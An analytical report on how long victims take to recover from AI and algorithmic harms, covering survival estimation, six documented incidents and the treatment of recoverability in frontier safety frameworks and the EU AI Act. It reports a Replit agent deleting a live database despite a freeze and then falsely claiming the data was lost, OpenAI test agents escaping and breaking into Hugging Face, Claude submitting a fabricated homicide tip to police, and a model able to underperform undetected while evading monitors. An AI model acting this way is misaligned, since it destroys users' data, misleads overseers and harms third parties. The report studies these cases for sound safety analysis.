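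A database may include an incident without recording how it ended. News outlets report a system failure that happens on a particular day, but they usually don't report that a family paid off its last debt four years later. Popchanovska and colleagues add that companies make most of their technical fixes in private, while lawsuits and settlements are more likely to become public. A settlement date is therefore easier to find than a recovery date, but the settlement can come long before or long after the victim recovers.

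Some harms have no clear start or end date. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which it is unclear when the faulty algorithm came into use or when the harm to families could count as over. They also describe the difficulty of deciding whether to treat such a case as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. One record is easier to manage, but it cannot have a single recovery date if the families recovered at different times.

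The number of victims per record also varies widely. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for 2025 conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Most of the 12 concerned single cases or safety tests, but some combined many people's experiences. Averaging recovery time across such records would give a record of one person the same weight as a record of thousands.

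### Coding recoveries that have not finished

A database could still record recovery without waiting for every case to end. For each group of victims, the coder would need to enter:

- the date of onset, or the earliest and latest possible dates
- the baseline to which the group is expected to return
- the last date on which the group had definitely not recovered
- the first date on which it definitely had, if there is one
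- whether the group has recovered, is still unresolved or can never recover

In the hypothetical benefits case, the 800 families who caught up would have one entry and the 200 who lost their homes would have another. The second entry would still be unresolved at five years, so its recovery time would be censored, meaning it is known only to be longer than five years.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each case for as long as anyone was following it. If dᵢ cases recover on day tᵢ, out of nᵢ that were still under observation and unrecovered just before, the estimated share still unrecovered after day t is

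S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all recovery days tᵢ up to t

Suppose a database has eight cases. Five recovered after 1, 2, 2, 5 and 30 days. The other three were still unresolved when last observed, at 10, 60 and 90 days.

| Day | Cases still under observation and unrecovered | Recoveries that day | Estimated share still unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 87.5% × 5/7 = 62.5% |
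| 5 | 5 | 1 | 62.5% × 4/5 = 50% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 50% × 2/3 = 33.3% |

The case last observed on day 10 counts in the first three rows and then drops out, so only three cases remain on day 30. The median recovery time is 5 days, the first day on which the unrecovered share falls to half. An analyst who dropped the three unresolved cases would get a median of 2 days and conclude that everybody recovers within a month, whereas including them gives an estimate that a third do not.

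The difference in the mean is larger. The five finished cases lasted 8 days on average, while the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve gives an average of about 36 of the first 90 days unrecovered. The full mean is unknown because the last cases have not ended.

These figures are rough because there are only eight cases. The estimated share stays at exactly 50 per cent from day 5 to day 30, so some software would report the midpoint, 17.5 days, as the median.

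A more serious problem is that the method assumes cases drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to recovery. This may be true of patients who move house, but it is probably not true of news coverage. Journalists may lose interest in a case because the company has fixed the problem, or because the victims are still struggling and nothing new has happened. In the example, the share still unrecovered after day 30 would be 25 per cent if the case last observed on day 10 recovered that same day, and 37.5 per cent if it never recovered.

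Adding these fields to existing records would therefore achieve little by itself. If coders had only the first article about each incident, nearly every case would be censored within days of onset, and the curve would be almost useless beyond the first week. Somebody would have to check on the victims at fixed intervals, such as 30 days, six months and a year, even if the incident was no longer in the news.

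## Recovery times in documented incidents

Six incidents with unusually full public records show how far real recoveries can be timed. Four involve AI agents and happened between July 2025 and July 2026. The other two are government programmes, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Recovery time for each incident runs from the onset of the harm, through detection, containment and the return of service, until the victims are whole again, as far as money and restored records can do that.

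### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent deleted the app's live database on 18 July, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

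The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could get the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses changes to its database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data, according to Vanlightly, a software engineer. The AI Incident Database adds that the false statement delayed the recovery. The length of the delay is unclear, but it was probably a few days at most.

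The delay could easily have been longer. If Lemkin had believed the agent and SaaStr had rebuilt about 2,400 records by hand, at ten minutes each, the work would have taken 400 hours, or ten weeks for one full-time employee. The harm would have been just as reversible, but recovery would have taken much longer, only because the person in charge of the repair had bad information from the system that had caused the damage.

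The AI Incident Database also records "significant data loss", which is hard to reconcile with a successful rollback. The phrase may come from early reports. A grader who relied only on that summary would probably classify a temporary loss as permanent.

### The AWS interruption

The second case is an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in mid-December 2025. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. The newspaper's sources said Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

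Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It says the cause was a misconfigured access role, which could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. This explanation is compatible with an agent having made the destructive change, since an agent may be able to make such a change only because a person gave it too much access. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

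The dispute affects whether this counts as an AI incident, but not the recovery time. Amazon called the event "brief" in its public reply and gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

The damage was small. The outage affected one tool, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. If customers used the tool equally in every region, the 13-hour outage disrupted as much use as a worldwide outage of 20 minutes would have. Since the tool only displays spending, most customers presumably suffered no lasting loss.

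### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents carried out the whole intrusion themselves. People at OpenAI had set up the test and reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack began on 9 July and ended on 13 July. The agents seem to have reached Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July, so an assessor who counts only the harm to Hugging Face should subtract two days from every interval that starts on 9 July.

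Sources differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which implies detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or perhaps the day before. The company also promised that serious alerts would reach a member of staff within minutes "any day of the week", so its monitoring may have picked up the intrusion on the Saturday, before anybody acted on it.

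OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to detect the incident. Its employees began to see signs on 18 or 19 July that the agents had escaped from the test, according to Reuters reporting that Forlini cites. That was nine or ten days after the attack began and at least five days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which may be true, but it did not mention how late the discovery was. The incident therefore has two detection delays, one for the victim and one for the company whose agents did the damage. Hugging Face could contain the attack without knowing who was behind it, but other victims had to wait for OpenAI, which found that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners on 28 July, 19 days after the attack began.

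By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, so its main repairs took no more than a week from onset. It had found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. But it was still replacing other credentials as a precaution and checking whether the agents had reached any customers' or partners' data. The recovery time for those customers is therefore censored at seven days.

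Hugging Face sped up the repair by using language models to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the agents, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A smaller victim without the hardware to run such a model might have needed much longer to recover from the same attack.

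OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped many of its research runs straight after the incident and later paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. On 18 August, 40 days after the attack began, its largest planned training run was still on hold. These 40 days are a poor measure of the severity of the harm. OpenAI was the source of the attack, part of the delay came from a separate worry about the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, and the company was trying to make its systems safer than before, since returning to the old baseline would have restored the weaknesses that let the agents out.

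OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of first picking up suspicious activity. That would be a great improvement on nine days, but the target does not limit how long the activity can go on before the monitoring picks it up.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police without any human involvement. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

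Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published an account two days later. The tip went unreported for 81 days, 72 before Anthropic noticed it and nine more before it told the police, who described the delay as two months and called it "unacceptable". Faster reporting could have eliminated only the last nine days. To shorten the first 72, Anthropic would have needed better monitoring of its tests, and it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts that monitoring.

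The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Containment usually follows detection, but here, by luck, the spam filter had in effect contained the harm at once, more than two months before anybody detected it.

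No investigator ever saw the tip, so nobody had anything to recover from, and the 81-day detection delay does not make this incident severe. The delay is still a good reason to worry about the next incident. If a detective had received the tip, those 81 days could have included interviews with innocent people and a false lead in a real family's case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters or rule-breakers. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to demand back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

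An algorithm played a limited part. From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials checked the ones that scored highest. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score, and in 2021 the country's data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Officials made the decision to demand the money back, under a harsh reading of the law that the courts supported for years. Families could also lose their benefits without a high score. In 2014, officials stopped the benefits of hundreds of families because they used a childminding agency that the officials suspected of fraud.

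This makes the onset hard to date, as Paeth and colleagues found when they tried to fit the scandal into the AI Incident Database. The whole injustice began around 2005, but the algorithm's part in it began in 2013. Detection is also hard to date. The parents knew at once that something was wrong, the National Ombudsman upheld complaints in 2017, the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. For this kind of harm, the delay that matters is the time until the responsible institution admits the harm, because repair cannot start before then.

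In December 2020 the government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims and were aiming to finish in 2027. If they do, recovery will have taken about 14 years from the model's introduction, or 22 from the first wrongful demands.

Even those figures measure the government's progress in processing its files. The official end date is a fair estimate of when the state will finish paying, but it is only loosely related to when the parents will recover.

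### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began with a pilot in July 2015 and went national in 2016. Its algorithm used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight.

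The method fails for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and honestly claims benefits for the second half. The software spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of unemployment and seems to owe much of the benefit back. Officials had previously checked such mismatches before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the algorithm's result became the debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, so the algorithm played a larger part here than in the Netherlands.

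The Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people, when it approved a settlement in June 2021. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million, or an average of just under A$2,000 each.

A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the pilot, that the method had no proper legal basis. The detection delay is negative if measured from that warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a critical report in April 2017, but the government did not stop relying on averaged income until November 2019, more than four years after onset.

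The date of recovery depends on how recovery is defined. By the most generous definition, it came in July 2020, when the government began refunding the money, five years after the pilot started. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation, or about A$260 each if spread evenly over everyone with an unlawful debt. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, about A$1,100 each on the same basis, subject to the court's approval. By a stricter definition, recovery was still incomplete in late 2025, because the government was still settling what it owed ten years after onset.

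Few individuals waited that long for a refund. Someone who paid a debt in October 2019 and was refunded in August 2020 waited ten months, while someone from the first pilot could have waited five years. Measuring the whole scheme from the first victim's loss to the last victim's recovery therefore gives a longer time than most victims experienced. The same is true of the Dutch scandal. Neither government seems to have collected each victim's recovery time.

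### The six incidents on one clock

All the intervals below start at onset. For the two government programmes, "detection" is the date of the first critical report by an ombudsman. The Dutch interval starts with the introduction of the risk model.

| Incident | Onset | Detection | Containment | Service restored | Victims made whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 18 July 2025 | Same day | Same day | Unknown, probably days at most | Probably when the data came back |
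| AWS | Mid-December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, at most 13 hours | 13 hours, according to press reports | Probably 13 hours |
| Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | 2 to 4 days by Hugging Face, 9 or 10 by OpenAI | 4 days | Main repairs within 7 days | Unfinished at 7 days |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 72 days | At once, by a spam filter | No interruption | No known loss |
| Dutch benefits | 2013 | About 4 years | About 6 years | Unknown | Unfinished at 12 years |
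| Robodebt | July 2015 | 1 year 9 months | 4 years 4 months | No interruption | Refunds from 5 years, unfinished at 10 years |

The column for victims is the one required for a severity scale, but it has the weakest data. Three of its entries are censored and two are guesses. The containment dates are more reliable because companies and courts had their own reasons to establish them.

### How the ranking changes

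The list below ranks the incidents by immediate damage, so that recovery time can be compared with an ordinary count. It uses the harm an assessor could have seen in the first week. The order involves some judgement, since nobody has put a price on most of these losses.

| Incident | Rank by damage in the first week | Rank by time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | 3 |
| Replit | 2 | 4 |
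| AWS | 3 | 5 |
| Dutch benefits | 4= | 1 |
| Robodebt | 4= | 2 |
| False police tip | 6 | 6 |

Hugging Face ranks first by immediate damage because the agents took over part of a platform that many other companies depend on. It drops to third by recovery time because a skilled security team repaired most of the damage within a week. Replit drops from second to fourth because the agent wiped out an entire database but a working checkpoint existed. The AWS outage was minor from the start, and it falls from third to fifth because the two government programmes now rank above it.

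The government programmes, by contrast, rise in the ranking because their harm grew over years. In its first week, each had produced at most a few wrong decisions, which looked like routine debt collection on paper. The harm grew because the institutions kept defending their decisions, and the victims often had no savings to absorb a sudden debt. The Dutch scandal ranks above Robodebt because it has gone on longer and many Dutch parents were still waiting for a decision long after most Australians had their refunds. Both recoveries were unfinished when last observed, so this order could still change.

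The false tip stays last because it did no known damage. If recovery were measured to the date the police learned of the tip, its recovery time would be counted as 81 days and it would rank third, above the break-in at Hugging Face. An assessor therefore has to check whether there was any shortfall from baseline before measuring how long it lasted.

The four agent incidents are in the same order in both columns, so recovery time adds nothing to their ranking. However, the Replit rollback may have taken less than 13 hours, in which case Replit and AWS would swap places.

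The big changes in rank also depend on counting only the first week. If harm were counted over each incident's whole course, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal would rank first and second by number of people harmed, and ranking by recovery time would mainly reverse those two. A full count of victims and money would therefore have been enough to identify the worst cases without measuring recovery.

That count took years, as did observing the recoveries, so an official in 2015 could have had neither. But the official could have asked how long a family on benefits would need to recover from a wrongful debt, and how soon the agency would be likely to admit a mistake. Honest answers would have suggested years, and could have been given before the first letter went out. Recovery time would have been most useful as an estimate made in advance.

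### The limits of six cases

The six cases in the table are not enough to conclude that harm from AI agents lasts for days while harm from automated bureaucracy lasts for decades. The agent incidents are all recent. The oldest was less than 17 months old in December 2026, so none of them could have shown a ten-year recovery. At the same age, Robodebt had only just begun to attract widespread complaints.

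The victims also differ in ways unrelated to the technology. The agents mostly harmed technology companies or their customers, and these companies had logs, checkpoints and engineers on call. The government programmes harmed people who had to prove their innocence to the institution that accused them. An agent with access to a benefits system could presumably do the same kind of damage as Robodebt, and a faulty formula in a cloud company's billing software might do very little harm.

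The six cases do not establish a typical recovery time, because only the Replit and AWS recoveries have clearly finished. The sample also omits whole categories, such as deaths, wrongful arrests and psychological harm from chatbots.

These incidents are on the list because somebody documented them, often the company responsible. Anthropic found the false tip by searching its own logs and then published the result. The police had the tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it, and they would probably never have found out if Anthropic had not looked.

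## Recoverability in frontier developers' safety frameworks

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, publish safety frameworks to prevent severe harm. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the safeguards it promises to add if a model has them. In its main framework, OpenAI also considers whether anyone could remedy a harm, but only to help decide which risks to track. How long recovery would take does not affect the risk level OpenAI assigns.

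### The five criteria

The current text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) seems to be version 2, from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, but the threshold OpenAI applied to a new model, Astra, in September closely follows version 2.

OpenAI tracks a capability, meaning something a model can do, if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

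- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
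- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome has happened, people feel the severe harm at once, or the harm is inevitable because nobody has a workable way to remedy it.

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for severe harm and handles lesser harms through its other safety policies. Robodebt's A$1.76 billion of unlawful debts would be less than a hundredth of that threshold.

Three kinds of capability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI calls the risk from self-improvement "potentially irremediable" because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration could cause harms that are hard to predict. It does not say which half of the fifth criterion the other two meet.

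### Four test cases

The "or" in the fifth criterion means that a harm needs to meet only one of its two conditions. A harm can arrive fast or slowly and can be remediable or not, which gives four combinations. The cases below are invented, and each is assumed to meet the other four criteria.

| Case | Onset | Remediable? | Tracked? | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack shuts down a country's payment systems and costs $300 billion | Fast | Yes | Yes | 1 year |
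| A chemical attack kills 5,000 people in an afternoon | Fast | No | Yes | Never |
| AI research accelerates over several months until developers lose control of their models | Slow | No | Yes | Possibly never |
| Faulty lending software wrongly refuses loans for eight years and costs borrowers $300 billion | Slow | Yes | No | 15 years |

Only the lending case fails the criterion, although its victims take 15 times as long to recover as those of the payments attack. The criterion is a yes-or-no test of whether a harm qualifies, so it cannot grade recovery, and it can exclude a harm that takes longer to recover from than one it includes.

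It is also unclear what a remedy has to achieve. It could mean stopping a harm before it becomes severe, which is close to containment, or restoring the victims afterwards, which is recovery. The first reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI is describing harms that become inevitable once something has gone wrong. The second reading would also have an odd result. Every risk of thousands of deaths would meet the criterion automatically, because nobody can restore the dead, so the criterion would matter only for injuries and financial losses.

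Suppose a popular chatbot contributes to 3,000 suicides over five years. OpenAI would not track this risk on the first reading, because the developer could have fixed the chatbot after the first few deaths, but would track it on the second, because death is irreversible. If the first reading is right, the criterion isn't about recovery in this report's sense, despite the word "irremediable".

OpenAI uses two capability levels for each risk it tracks. A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if they open up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too. Because the levels differ in novelty, a familiar kind of attack that took victims 20 years to recover from could rank below a new kind that took them a month.

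Recoverability seems to have influenced some of the reasoning. In explaining the Critical level for biology, OpenAI mentions that society would have few safeguards against a new pathogen that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. But the threshold is whether the model could help an expert create such a pathogen, or could make a biological threat without human involvement.

### The case for waiting

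OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that its five criteria pick out the risks the company should prepare for in advance. This is the best argument for the fifth criterion, that the harm be sudden or unstoppable. If a harm builds up slowly and can be stopped, the developer can release the model, watch for trouble and correct it. The developer has no such chance with a sudden or unstoppable harm, so the safeguards have to be in place before release.

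A rough calculation shows when this works. If a harm would total H and builds up evenly over a time T, and somebody stops it after a time d, then

loss from waiting = H × d / T

In the lending case, H is $300 billion and T is eight years. If the lenders correct the software after six months, the loss is about $19 billion, well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If they take as long as the Australian government took to contain Robodebt, four years and four months, the loss is about $163 billion. The argument for waiting therefore depends on a short detection delay and an institution willing to act. The formula covers only the harm done before containment, and the borrowers still have to recover afterward.

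Whether a flaw is remediable depends partly on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The same flaw could therefore be remediable in one release and irremediable in another. OpenAI requires a new assessment if releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) would make the old one inapplicable.

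Waiting for confirmation could be especially dangerous with AI self-improvement. One of OpenAI's two signs of the Critical level is that a model produces a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that about three more generations would have gone by before anyone could confirm this sign. At the 2024 pace, those would have taken about 60 weeks. The other sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human, should appear earlier, so the slower sign is only a fallback, but it is a weak one for the only risk that OpenAI explicitly describes as potentially irremediable.

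### The objection from persuasion

Mowshowitz accepts the fifth criterion's basic logic that a harm can reasonably be left out of the framework if people can muddle through after it starts. He disagrees with OpenAI about persuasion, which OpenAI included as a category in the first version of the framework and removed in the second.

In the first version, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz argues that such a harm might be remediable in theory but not in practice, because the model could persuade the people who would have to stop it not to. It could also convince them that it was not very persuasive, and perhaps do the same to other AI systems. He thinks this problem begins well below the Critical level.

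This objection is a good one, because assessors can easily call a harm remediable without asking who would remedy it. The Replit agent was not especially persuasive, but its false claim that the data was gone delayed the repair. For years, officials in the Netherlands and Australia had the power to stop the harm but kept defending it instead. An assessor who asked only whether a remedy existed would have correctly classed all three harms as remediable but learned little about how long the remedy would take.

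It is less certain that OpenAI removed persuasion because of the fifth criterion. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and referred in the same sentence to its definition of severe harm, but did not say which criterion they failed. Mowshowitz could find no other technical explanation, so the inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

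Mowshowitz has a broader complaint about unknown risks, which had their own category in the first version. Under the second version, OpenAI adds a risk to the framework once it understands the risk. The fifth criterion makes adding one harder, because someone must first know how quickly the harm would arrive and what could be done about it.

### The other frameworks

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* informed its five criteria. Mowshowitz, who criticized the "instantaneous or irremediable" requirement when Meta proposed it, traces OpenAI's use of it to that framework.

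OpenAI did not carry recoverability over into its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. These thresholds still measure harm in deaths and money, though they are much lower than the *Preparedness Framework*'s thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

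The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or some technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. The Tier 3 definition is almost word for word the Critical threshold of the older framework. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not list duration as a factor.

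Forms of the word "remediation" appear three times in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, twice about OpenAI's response to safety incidents and once about a plan for correcting its own failures to follow the EU's code of practice. The framework does not contain the words "irreversible", "irremediable" or "recovery". In the *Preparedness Framework*, "remediation" refers to fixing OpenAI's own defences, such as patching a newly discovered jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training), and the word does not concern victims in either document.

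OpenAI's newer framework covers harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, so it again covers a risk close to persuasion, under a different name. OpenAI has not defined any tiers for this risk. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which in effect treats manipulation as remediable.

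In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. Flynn, King and Dragan write that the company matches its response to the severity of the risk, but their summary does not mention reversibility or recovery time.

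Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels", which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. These could in principle cover slower or milder harms that a framework for catastrophes would miss, but like the old levels, they describe what a model can do.

The same approach is common across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It lists capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share, and defines them as points at which a specific capability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

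### Testing before release

Basing levels on capabilities is practical for developers because they can test a capability before anyone gets hurt. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and continued testing.

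OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have come across those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

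On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, the first time it had done so for any model. Two days later it released Astra with stronger safeguards. The whole process took less than four weeks. Testing recovery in the same way would mean letting an attack happen and following the victims for years, or estimating their recovery from past attacks, which may have been quite different.

A developer can also run capability tests on its own, whereas estimating recovery from a power cut or the theft of a medical database requires information from grid operators, hospitals and patients. This independence also has a drawback. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the tracked levels but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

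Capability tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single result as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. Models can also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection in tests where the company pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra was otherwise better than its predecessor at respecting safety restrictions, so this result is not evidence that it normally underperforms on purpose. Still, the main advantage of capability levels over recovery time is that developers can test for them before release, and that advantage will shrink if models get better at hiding what they can do.

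### What capability levels leave out

Suppose the same AI-assisted attack encrypts the records of two hospitals. The first is running normally after four days because it has a recent backup that the attackers could not reach. The second has no usable backup and spends 14 months rebuilding its records from paper files and patients' memories. The second recovery takes about 100 times as long, but the difference comes from the hospitals' backups, so no test of the model would reveal it.

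This omission may not matter much for the decision OpenAI's levels are meant to inform. Before releasing a model that could attack almost anybody, a developer has to consider hospitals without backups as well as those with them. The omission matters more when someone has to compare risks or choose between safeguards. Helping hospitals keep better backups could prevent more harm than making the model slightly more likely to refuse a request, but it would not change the model's level.

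OpenAI judges some of its safeguards by the time taken to detect and contain a problem, rather than the time taken to recover from it. The *Preparedness Framework* suggests measuring how long the company takes to patch a new jailbreak, and how quickly its human monitoring teams detect and act on misuse. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also began to expect staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert about it is false.

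Capability levels also miss harms that require little capability. Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, would have met neither the "net new" criterion nor the severity criterion, and no frontier developer would have had reason to test for it. This omission is reasonable for a framework about frontier models.

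## Recoverability in AI law and incident reporting

The European Union's AI Act makes irreversibility part of the test for one kind of serious incident, which most company frameworks don't do. Laws in California and New York use deaths and financial damage instead. None of these laws sets a recovery time in days or years, but draft guidance from the European Commission comes close to doing so.

### Which uses count as high-risk

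Many of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, and Article 7 allows the Commission to add a new one only if it falls within an area the annex already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*).

Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act gives the Commission eleven factors to weigh. The ninth, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical solutions available. Under this factor, outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

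This rule makes the factor less useful for comparing systems. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so every candidate has at least one outcome that automatically counts as not easily reversible. Suppose one system wrongly rejects tenants, and a clerk reverses most of its mistakes the same afternoon. Another wrongly advises social workers to take children from their parents. If both harm fundamental rights, neither outcome counts as easily reversible under the ninth factor, and the Commission has to distinguish the systems by other factors, such as the intensity of the harm.

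The rule does keep a company from arguing that its appeals process makes every mistake reversible. Even the Dutch and Australian victims could appeal, at least in theory.

### What "irreversible" means

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of several kinds of harm. One of these is harm to the running of critical infrastructure, which counts only if it amounts to a "serious and irreversible disruption". The OECD uses the same phrase in its definition of a serious AI incident, but its definition of an ordinary AI incident includes any disruption of critical infrastructure.

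The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, explains how companies should apply the definition. The role of recovery differs for each kind of harm.

| Harm | Role of recovery in the draft | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Death | None | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | None, since temporary impairment can count | 15 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Must be irreversible | 2 days |
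| Infringement of fundamental rights | None, but must be significant and large-scale | 15 days, or 2 if it is a "widespread infringement" |
| Serious harm to property | Permanence is one of five factors | 15 days |
| Serious harm to the environment | Duration and reversibility are two of four factors | 15 days |

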